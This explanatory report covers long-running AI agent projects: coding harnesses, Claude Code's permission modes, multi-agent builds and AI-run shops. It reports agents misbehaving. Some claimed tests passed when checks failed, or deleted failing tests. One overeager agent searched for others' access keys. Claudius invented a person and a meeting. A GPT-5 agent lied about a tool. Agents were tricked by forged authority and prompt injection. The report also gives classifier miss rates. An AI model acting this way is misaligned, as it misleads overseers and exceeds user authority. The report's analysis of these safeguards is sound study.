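The harness has three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The planner leaves out technical details, because a wrong choice there would affect everything built on it. A generator writes the code in stages called sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would and grades it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives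 a list of faults.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on a contract that defines "done". The generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, the evaluator objects to anything vague or missing, and they exchange files until both agree. These contracts replace the fixed list of 200 features, so the agents write each sprint's tests shortly before its code, when they know more about the application. One contract, for the level editor in a game-making program, had 27 criteria.

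In the main trial, the planner turned a one-sentence request for a tool for making retro video games into a specification with 16 features in ten sprints. Prabaker says the run took about six hours and cost about $200. Anthropic also gave the request to a single agent running the same model, Opus 4.5, and reports that the full harness cost over 20 times as much, so the single agent's run would have cost less than $10.

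The cheap version looked plausible, with editors for levels and characters, but the game itself was broken. Characters appeared on the screen, but no key moved them. In the expensive version, the character moved and the game was playable, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. The evaluator had found faults that are hard to see by reading code, including a server routing fault that the ordinary automated tests had missed.

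The comparison covers one run of each setup, and the engineer who built the harness judged both. The single agent did not get $200 for further attempts, so some of the improvement may come from the larger budget. The evaluator also needed a lot of human work. Early versions identified real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the sprint. Several times, the engineer read the logs, found where he disagreed with the evaluator's judgement and rewrote its prompt.

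For the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. It used this simpler harness to build a browser-based music production program. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours without the job being split into pieces. The evaluator still sent the work back twice. In the first round it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in the second that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

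The finished program had a working mixer and timeline, and its built-in assistant could compose a short piece from written requests. Prabaker and Wilson thought the application was well developed but the music was poor. Claude could operate every control but couldn't hear the result, so the evaluator couldn't tell that the music was poor.

### Why Opus 4.5 no longer needed context resets

The November harness began every coding session with an empty context window, largely because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* suggested a prompt telling the model to save its progress rather than stop early because of its token budget. In long coding runs, the behavior persisted strongly enough that the harness had to deal with it.

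Compaction kept the same agent running, so "anxiety" about the context limit could still arise. A full reset fixed this, but it used extra tokens and took more time, and anything missing from the handoff file was lost.

Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so Anthropic removed the reset and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. The company's accounts differ slightly on when the behavior stopped. Prabaker said in the talk that it affected Opus 4.5 and disappeared with Opus 4.6.

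Opus 4.5 still had other weaknesses. It tried to do too much at once when given only a short request, and it needed sprints. Anthropic first simplified the harness radically, but the results got worse and it was unclear why. It then removed one part at a time to learn which ones it could drop. Without the planner, even Opus 4.6 built a less ambitious application. The evaluator was no longer worth the money on tasks the model could already do reliably, but it remained useful on harder ones. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, on the company's hosted agent service, makes the general point that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date.

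Claude Code itself now does some of what the November harness did. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the agent used to depend on CLAUDE.md for memory and guidance, and now also has a memory feature and skills to carry information between sessions.

### Permission modes

An operator can't approve every command in a build that runs for hours, so they have to decide in advance what the agent may do without approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's six settings for this.

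| Mode | What runs without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands within the project | Code the user will review afterwards |
| Plan | Reading and exploring; no edits until the user approves a plan | Studying code before changing it |
| Auto | Everything, unless a classifier blocks it | Long tasks |
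| Don't ask | Only tools the user approved beforehand | Locked-down scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

Users can also add their own rules, and a rule that forbids a tool applies even in bypass mode. Bypass mode still asks before deleting something like the home folder. Asking Claude in the chat to change the mode has no effect. In auto mode, the classifier blocks the agent from typing into its own terminal window to operate Claude Code's menus. Hermes protects its approval settings less well, since its agent can apparently write to the file that contains them.

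Manual mode was the usual default until August 2026. Users approve almost every request they see, and many had switched to bypass mode to avoid the interruptions. Auto mode is Anthropic's compromise between the two. It launched as a preview in March (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and became generally available in July. On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Sessions started by a script still begin in Manual.

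### What the classifier catches and misses

The classifier is a second model that checks an action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing the project skip this check because neither does damage that is hard to reverse. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through it. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions the agent requests. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad command, and removes the results of earlier actions because they can contain prompt injections. A separate filter scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if something looks like an injection.

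The check has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again in the second stage and writes out its reasoning. In March, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
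|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use by cutting the number of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones. An "overeager" action is one where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by searching for other people's access keys after its own had failed. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

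In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who wrote "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) had not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. OpenClaw's November template has the same weakness, because it also lets the agent act whenever it believes the user asked.

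When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to the user. If a script started the session and nobody is there to decide, Claude Code shuts the process down.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than a programmer at work. Given the size of the gap, auto mode would probably still do better than an average user, though perhaps not better than a careful one. Anthropic still advises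 people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

The same announcement includes tests by outside companies. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with invented cases, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections against three newer Claude models, and none succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded on average in bypass mode, so that result is mostly due to the models' own resistance to prompt injection.

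Auto mode has much more trouble with less obvious cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* covers an earlier outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions in that test, and many of those it missed were file edits that never reached the classifier.

### Eight repositories and one reviewer

Another way to supervise an agent is to let it work undisturbed and review its output. Dan Holloran, a software developer, describes doing this in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (2026). His Mac mini, which has no screen, starts Claude Code five times a day, every five hours from 01:05 to 21:05. The agents look after eight of his repositories (projects with their version histories), including his blog, several web applications and a command-line tool.

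A timer runs a script that loads the access keys, checks how much of Holloran's usage allowance is left and starts an Opus session with a long file of instructions. This session, the orchestrator, lists tasks in a fixed order: repairs to a broken main version, pull requests that fail their automated checks, his review comments, open issues and finally ideas for improvements. It gives each task to a worker, a session running on the cheaper Sonnet model with a short brief and a fresh copy of the code.

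Before opening a pull request, the worker must run the repository's tests and send its changes to a separate Opus process for review. The reviewer sees only the changed lines, not the worker's reasoning. The worker fixes any issues and resubmits until the reviewer replies "No issues found". This setup resembles Anthropic's generator and evaluator, except that the reviewer reads the code instead of operating the finished program.

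Holloran reviews the work at one point, just before it is merged into the main version. The agents use their own GitHub account, which can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them, so a worker that ignored its instructions still couldn't merge its own code. Holloran receives a pull request only after every automated check has passed. Each one lists the checks, the number of review rounds and any findings the worker skipped, with reasons, and he reads the skipped findings first. When a decision is his to make, the orchestrator adds it to a numbered list of questions instead of guessing.

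In one November run, the agents opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. The high share he accepted suggests that most of the work was usable, but he hasn't published the total for the five months or the number of merged changes that later caused trouble. The pace also raises doubts about how carefully he reviewed the changes. If "a few hours" meant four, he had about seven minutes for each merged request, which is plenty for a routine update but little for a new feature.

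Holloran considers the agents' notes more useful than the volume of code. Whenever something broke in an interesting way, the orchestrator wrote down what happened, why, and what to do next time. After five months there were 98 notes, including some that corrected earlier ones. He also found that workers sometimes reported that tests passed when the automated checks on GitHub failed, an instance of the old problem of agents marking unfinished work as done.

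A review before merging doesn't cover what the agents do or spend up to that point. After Holloran made his repositories private, the automated checks used up a month's allowance of computing time in 11 days. He also lists a "trust boundary I got wrong", which involved both strangers' comments on pull requests and access tokens that leaked into session transcripts. A stranger's comment can contain a prompt injection, and a worker that reads it may act on it long before Holloran has a pull request to reject.

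## Many agents on one project

Holloran could read each change before merging it because his agents opened only a few dozen pull requests in a run. When hundreds of agents are changing the same program, nobody can read every change, so the outcome depends on how the agents divide the work and how well automatic checks catch their mistakes.

Three projects in 2026 used teams ranging from 16 to about 10,000 agents. In January, Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company, which makes a code editor, had set hundreds of agents to write a web browser. In February, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler, which turns code in the C language into instructions a processor can run. In September, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium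 Prize Problem*, about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

| | C compiler | Web browser | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak | About 10,000 in the successful group |
| Duration | Two weeks | About a week for the main run | 88 hours, plus 17 to write the proof in checkable form |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Unpublished; trillions of tokens | "Millions of dollars" |
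| Starting instructions | Work in small pieces and continue until the compiler is perfect | Build a browser from scratch, following the web standards | One variant of the problem for each group |
| Division of work | Each agent claims a task by writing a file | Planners write tasks and workers carry them out | Groups try different approaches; organisation within a group unpublished |
| Human part | Writing and improving the tests | Writing the instructions; no intervention during a run | Choosing problems, moving agents, passing ideas between groups |
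| Checked result | Builds Linux and passes 99% of most test suites | Displays some real pages slowly; the published code at first did not compile | A proof that passed a computer check |

### Carlini's C compiler

Carlini ran each agent in its own Ralph loop, with a fresh container for every Claude Code session. In the prompt, he stated the goal and told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next and carry on until the result was perfect. The loop had no stopping condition, though one agent ended its loop by accidentally killing the shell that ran it. The agents worked without permission checks or internet access. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, at about $10 each.

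To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git accepted only one of the files and the other agent had to pick another task. An agent that finished its task merged the others' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and deleted its text file. Carlini used no coordinating agent and gave the agents no other way to communicate. Most agents took the next obvious problem, while a few had standing jobs such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

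This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was one enormous task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got around this with GCC, the standard free compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could hand more files to GCC until it found the one causing the failure. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

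Carlini spent most of his effort on tests like this one, which he had to write for a language model. Long output would fill the context window, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Agents also can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, so a quick option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could notice when it had broken something.

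The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines of code. It can build several databases, the game Doom, and Linux for three families of processor. On ordinary PC processors, it calls GCC to compile the code that starts Linux, because that code must fit into 32 kilobytes and Claude's compiler produced more than 60. Even with all optimisation switched off, GCC produces more efficient programs than Claude's compiler does. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but did not fully succeed.

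John Regehr, whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, examined the compiler in March. Regehr (2026) cites an earlier test in which it silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. In his own testing, he reduced each failure to a few lines of code and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix it. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 more programs from each tool and found no errors. These runs would very probably have revealed an error rate much above 1.5 in 100,000, but only in the parts of C that the tools cover.

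Regehr had thought that a compiler built around one set of tests might be hopeless at anything else, but 11 repairs were enough to show that this one wasn't. He still considered the bugs basic, like the mistakes of somebody who hadn't read the C standard carefully. He thought production compiler developers would not find the compiler useful even as a prototype.

### Why Cursor replaced equal agents with planners and workers

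Lin's browser began as a personal project with a single agent, which lost track of its plan and kept announcing that it had finished. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how he then added more agents, which at first all had equal status. They used one shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks, and had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or tried to use it when they weren't allowed to. Twenty agents did only as much work as one to three would have, because most were waiting.

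Carlini's locks caused less trouble than Cursor's, probably because each covered a single task. An agent that held a lock too long delayed only that task, whereas Cursor's lock guarded a file that every agent needed. Carlini's tests also gave the agents plenty of separate problems to work on.

Lin then dropped the lock and let a change fail if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes. No agent worked on the hard problems because none was responsible for them.

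Giving the agents different jobs helped, though it took several attempts. In one version, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance, a lead agent handed out the work and a judge decided whether to run another round, but the slowest worker held up everyone else. In the next version, the lead agent also did the planning. It had so many duties that it would sleep at random, stop other agents, do the work itself or declare the project finished too early.

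The system that ran for a week has planners and workers. A root planner studies the code and writes tasks but doesn't write code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, then sends the planner a report that includes any concerns and departures from the plan. Workers don't communicate with each other. Cursor removed an agent that had checked and merged the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

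Nobody could redirect a run once it had started. In Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), an interview about the browser, Lin says that he could only stop it. Any gap in the starting instructions could therefore affect a week of work. Agents that had to implement the web standards worked in detail on features that few sites use. The instructions were to build a browser from scratch but didn't specify which outside code to avoid, so the agents used a ready-made library for page layout. One agent switched off JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, because others were still writing the engine for it. Lin also found that "generate many tasks" produced only a few tasks, while a request for 20 to 100 led to much more ambitious plans.

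### Did the browser work?

Cursor announced the browser on 14 January and published more than a million lines of code. Two days later, the blogger embedding-shapes reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. The blogger could not find a commit among the last 100 that compiled cleanly, and noted that recent changes had been added despite failing checks. Cursor's announcement did not explain how to run the browser or identify a working version, so outsiders could not easily confirm what its video showed.

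Cursor had deliberately accepted some broken code. Lin said that when every commit had to be correct, a single typing error could halt the system while many agents rushed to fix it. He therefore let small errors through and found that their number stayed steady. He concluded that such a system needs a final clean-up before release, which the published version evidently hadn't had.

The blogger's suspicion that the browser had never compiled is weaker. The project had nearly 30,000 commits by late January, and 100 commits represent six minutes of work at the peak rate of about 1,000 an hour. Willison, whose post is also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, got a working browser window after Cursor added instructions. In the later interview, Lin showed him Wikipedia and CNN loading slowly but usably, without JavaScript. Cursor later judged in Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model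 economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

That report also describes a fairer test of the method. Cursor rebuilt the system and had it write SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor graded the result on millions of database queries with known answers, without telling the agents about the test, and then searched the code by hand for shortcuts. After four hours, the new system scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the models, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. All four new runs eventually reached 100%. They cost from $1,339, with a strong model planning and a cheap one doing the work, to $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles.

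With Grok 4.5 as the model, the old system made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace, but it also produced more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes. In the new system, planners record design decisions in shared documents so that two of them don't build the same thing in different ways. A neutral agent settles conflicting changes. Several reviewers examine the work with different information. For example, one may have a worker's full transcript and another only the code. The agents also maintain a memory file, a short guide to the project that the harness gives to every new agent.

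### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI started its run on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each from the Clay Mathematics Institute. It launched agents on every prize problem still open and on some easier problems. The agents worked in groups. Each agent could message others in its group, run code and read a stored copy of the web. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the equations never break down and others to prove that they can.

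People changed the direction of the work several times. Nearly 100 agents solved a related, easier problem in about 50 hours, which convinced OpenAI that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. Staff then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to build on. They also switched to a newer version of the model during the run. Later, they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and wrote new prompts from them. The group that found the proof had received such prompts. Cursor's browser project got much less steering. The common summary of the run, "10,000 agents for 88 hours", probably overstates the work, since many of the agents joined partway through.

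OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens produced for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The agents used an internal model whose real running cost is unknown, and neither estimate includes the text the agents read.

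Much less is public about how the successful group worked. OpenAI's account doesn't mention leaders, fixed roles or a shared task list, though the group may have had them. The agents on the problem sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each if there were 10,000 agents. OpenAI hasn't explained how an agent knew which messages to read or which ideas to drop. It hasn't published the prompts, though it offered to show them to two mathematicians who had been working on a related problem and are in a dispute with it over credit. OpenAI says it isolated and monitored the agents, but it doesn't describe what the monitoring found.

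The result is far easier to check than the process. GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Scientific American says this "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. OpenAI released the Lean version so that anyone can run the check.

### Gorman's objection

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, thinks most stories of successful unattended coding are wrong. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026), he argues that agents often declare success on a task they have failed, sometimes after deleting a failing test or writing the expected answer straight into the code. They then build the next task on the faulty work, and the errors multiply. He calls this "silent failing" and cites Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler as products that didn't work. He knows of no corroborated case of reliable long-running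 autonomy and doubts that anyone will achieve it with technology similar to today's.

The compiler's results partly support him. It passed 99% of most test suites but mistranslated, without any warning, about one in seven of the programs from one of Regehr's tools. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) found the same problem in eleven systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. All eleven had released defective translations, and their own checks had accepted 86 of them. The records for one system, VERT, contained 90 passes from a formal checking tool, but the tool had not reached the condition it needed to test in any of them.

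The compiler can build Linux and needed only 11 repairs to get through 400,000 random programs, so "didn't work" is too harsh. The browser is a poor example of silent failure because compiling it produced a list of errors and its automatic checks failed, but Cursor had decided to let the agents continue.

Cursor's SQLite runs are better evidence against Gorman, since all four reached a perfect score on a test the agents didn't know about. They don't establish reliability in general, since Cursor ran and graded them itself, on a task it had chosen because the old system had struggled with it. Lin had also wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but it went into "runaway spirals" and he had no time to adjust the prompts, so he used GPT-5.5 instead. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports a larger project, in which 64 copies of an early Fable 5 did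 most of the work of rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from Zig into Rust. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Unlike Cursor's browser agents, they had an old version of the program as a guide to what the new one should do.

Gorman also suspects that people often help their agents without realising it. At OpenAI the help was open and extensive, so the Navier–Stokes run is weak evidence that agents can work unattended. It isn't evidence of reliability either, because OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and reported solving one. But mathematicians can tolerate many failed attempts when a computer rejects the wrong proofs. Gorman is right that an agent's own report of success after a long run is worth little. But he goes too far in treating unreliable agents as incapable of reliable results, because the reliability of a result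 depends just as much on the final check.

### What an automatic check can replace

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it under fixed rules. It applies those rules equally to every line, while a person reading thousands of lines may get tired or trust the author. A successful check covers every case that the theorem covers. Lean can replace a human referee in checking whether the conclusion follows, and do that job better.

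A person still has to check that the theorem in the file is the one people wanted. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) argues that this is now the demanding part of the human work, though proofs that are easier to produce also make it easier to revise the statement and try again. For Navier–Stokes this work was manageable, because the Clay Institute had published the exact problem in 2000. The official wording allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's solution uses one. Lean can confirm that the proof fits this wording, but not that the version with a force is the one that matters most to physicists.

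Very little software has a specification that short. Developers mostly rely on tests, which compare a program's behaviour with the right answer on particular inputs. Tests can replace human review where there are plenty of right answers to compare with, as there are for database queries. A second program can supply the answers so nobody has to write them, as GCC did for Carlini's agents. But passing tests doesn't show how a program behaves on inputs nobody tried, and an attacker will search for those inputs. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in large companies' products, is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never verified themselves.

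Some qualities of code can't be checked against a right answer. With Fable 5 as the planner, both the old and the new version of Cursor's system passed the entire SQLite test, but the old one used 64,305 lines for the database engine and the new one used 9,908. Most programmers would much rather maintain the shorter one. Cursor could count the lines, but somebody has to read the code to find out whether it is well organised, and Lin admits that the company has only glanced at the version it published.

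Even a good test protects a project only if the agents can't change it and a failure has consequences. Cursor kept its SQLite test secret so the agents couldn't change it, but in its browser project, changes went in after the checks had failed. The tests themselves also need checking, as VERT's 90 empty passes show. Gorman recommends mutation testing, in which a developer deliberately adds faults to working code and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass, they would probably have missed the agents' mistakes too.

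## Project Vend: an agent that runs a shop

A shopkeeping agent has no compiler or proof checker to reject its mistakes, and its bank balance usually shows them only after the money is gone. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the experiment Project Vend. A second phase with newer models and improved tools went better. Andon Labs has since given agents a boutique, a café and a series of online businesses, and it compares models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine.

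### The first month

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the bootstrap prompt, which opens with "You are the owner of a vending machine" and tells the agent to make a profit by selling popular products from wholesalers. The agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also gives the locations of the machine and the stockroom and roughly how much they hold. The published text has a placeholder in place of the starting balance.

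Claudius decided what to stock and what to charge. It could search the web, send email, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack (a workplace chat service) and change the prices at the checkout. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff posed as the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge. They also restocked the refrigerator for an hourly fee and answered questions for free.

The shop lost money. Anthropic published the month's accounts only as a chart of the shop's net value. The steepest fall came from a large purchase of metal cubes. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and the agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans sell online for $15. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It sold Coke Zero for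 $3 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out.

Customers easily talked Claudius into discounts, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. The same willingness made it good at finding unusual products, such as a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, though it refused requests for dangerous ones.

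### The blue blazer

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

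Claudius then noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where the security team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to selling snacks.

Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended. The agent had come across some real inconsistencies, since its instructions described a Slack channel as email. Luckily, the meeting it invented seems to have helped it return to normal. If it had invented a payment in the same notes instead, the shop could have lost money.

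### New tools, new colleagues and three cities

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on this phase, also lists new tools. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and reminders it could set for itself. It could also send payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered. Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to check every purchase.

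The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare as the phase went on, but Anthropic conceded that the shop couldn't yet reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a request for it. Claudius had not done this research before quoting prices for the metal cubes. Under the procedure, its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic.

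The other major change, adding a manager, worked less well. Anthropic made a second agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive, to set targets such as 100 sales in a week and to approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Seymour Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the full price of an item rather than part of it. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. In one message to Claudius, it also miscalculated the amount left to reach its sales target by $64.

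On some nights Claudius and the shop's chief executive, Seymour Cash, exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer prompts. It concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Seymour Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. Seymour Cash also relied mostly on what Claudius told it about the shop, whereas Anthropic's evaluator for coding agents could test the finished program.

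A third agent, Clothius, was more successful. It designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius had a separate job, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

### Customers who set out to cheat

Claudius became much better at honest trade but was still easy to fool. An engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. After a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job of chief executive, and the people running the project had to reverse the result.

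Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions of the set-up in their newsroom. According to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. The reporters produced an official-looking document in which the company's board suspended the chief executive's authority. After some argument, the chief executive gave way too, and everything in the machine was free.

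Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents ran on six models and had sold a little over $14,000 of goods to more than 500 people. None had made a meaningful profit, although Andon's staff regularly stepped in. In the worst case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" at which it agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own estimate, it had taken orders that would cost $493,345 to fill and had earned $40. When somebody asked whether this was viable, it wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders.

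Other customers copied an Andon employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to agree to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only display names, the same weakness that let a stranger take over Ash on Discord. The sales did not go through because a person had to complete each purchase. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent tried to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a customer who pretended to have a million dollars.

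Y Combinator's company profile, *Andon Labs*, includes the slogan "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage", but Andon decided to keep a human in the loop for high-stakes actions in its own machines until it was sure that the models and controls could withstand attempts to trick them. That was sensible, since the person at the checkout kept the two potentially most expensive incidents in its report from causing serious losses.

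Andon's staff read almost every conversation with customers. Other models check the rest of the agents' output in short, overlapping segments and report anything suspicious, and a reasoning model later reviews the history in longer segments. Andon also gives the agents a place to keep notes, tells them nobody else can see it, and reads the notes. Asking the agents directly is less reliable. One agent running on GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart. When an employee doubted this, it made up a name and a list of inputs for the program, and when threatened with a shutdown, it promised to stop using it. Andon saw no agent refuse maintenance or resist being shut down.

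### A boutique, a café and online businesses

By 2026 Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to a launch post reproduced in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave control of it to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April. Luna has a budget of $100,000 and a company credit card, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), so it can spend money in a way Claudius could not. It also has a phone, email and access to the shop's cameras, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*.

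Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. It also advertised for staff, interviewed them by phone and decided whom to hire, though it didn't always say at the start of a call that it was an AI. The employees greet customers and stock the shelves. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post published in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure of its strategy. Andon Labs is the tenant and legal employer, so it carries the long-term obligations. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs guarantees the employees' pay.

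In August Andon announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. This was probably the first time an AI manager had fired somebody. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and it recommended the firing only after Andon told it to search its memory for its rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna would probably have been less likely to lose track of the policy if it had been in a file loaded at startup.

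The business has done poorly. Early on, the founders reported about $15,000 spent on stock and $2,000 in sales. An employee interviewed in *the first human fired by ai* (Pirate Wires, 2026) called Luna "a damn near non-entity" as a boss and was more worried by its failure to make the shop profitable.

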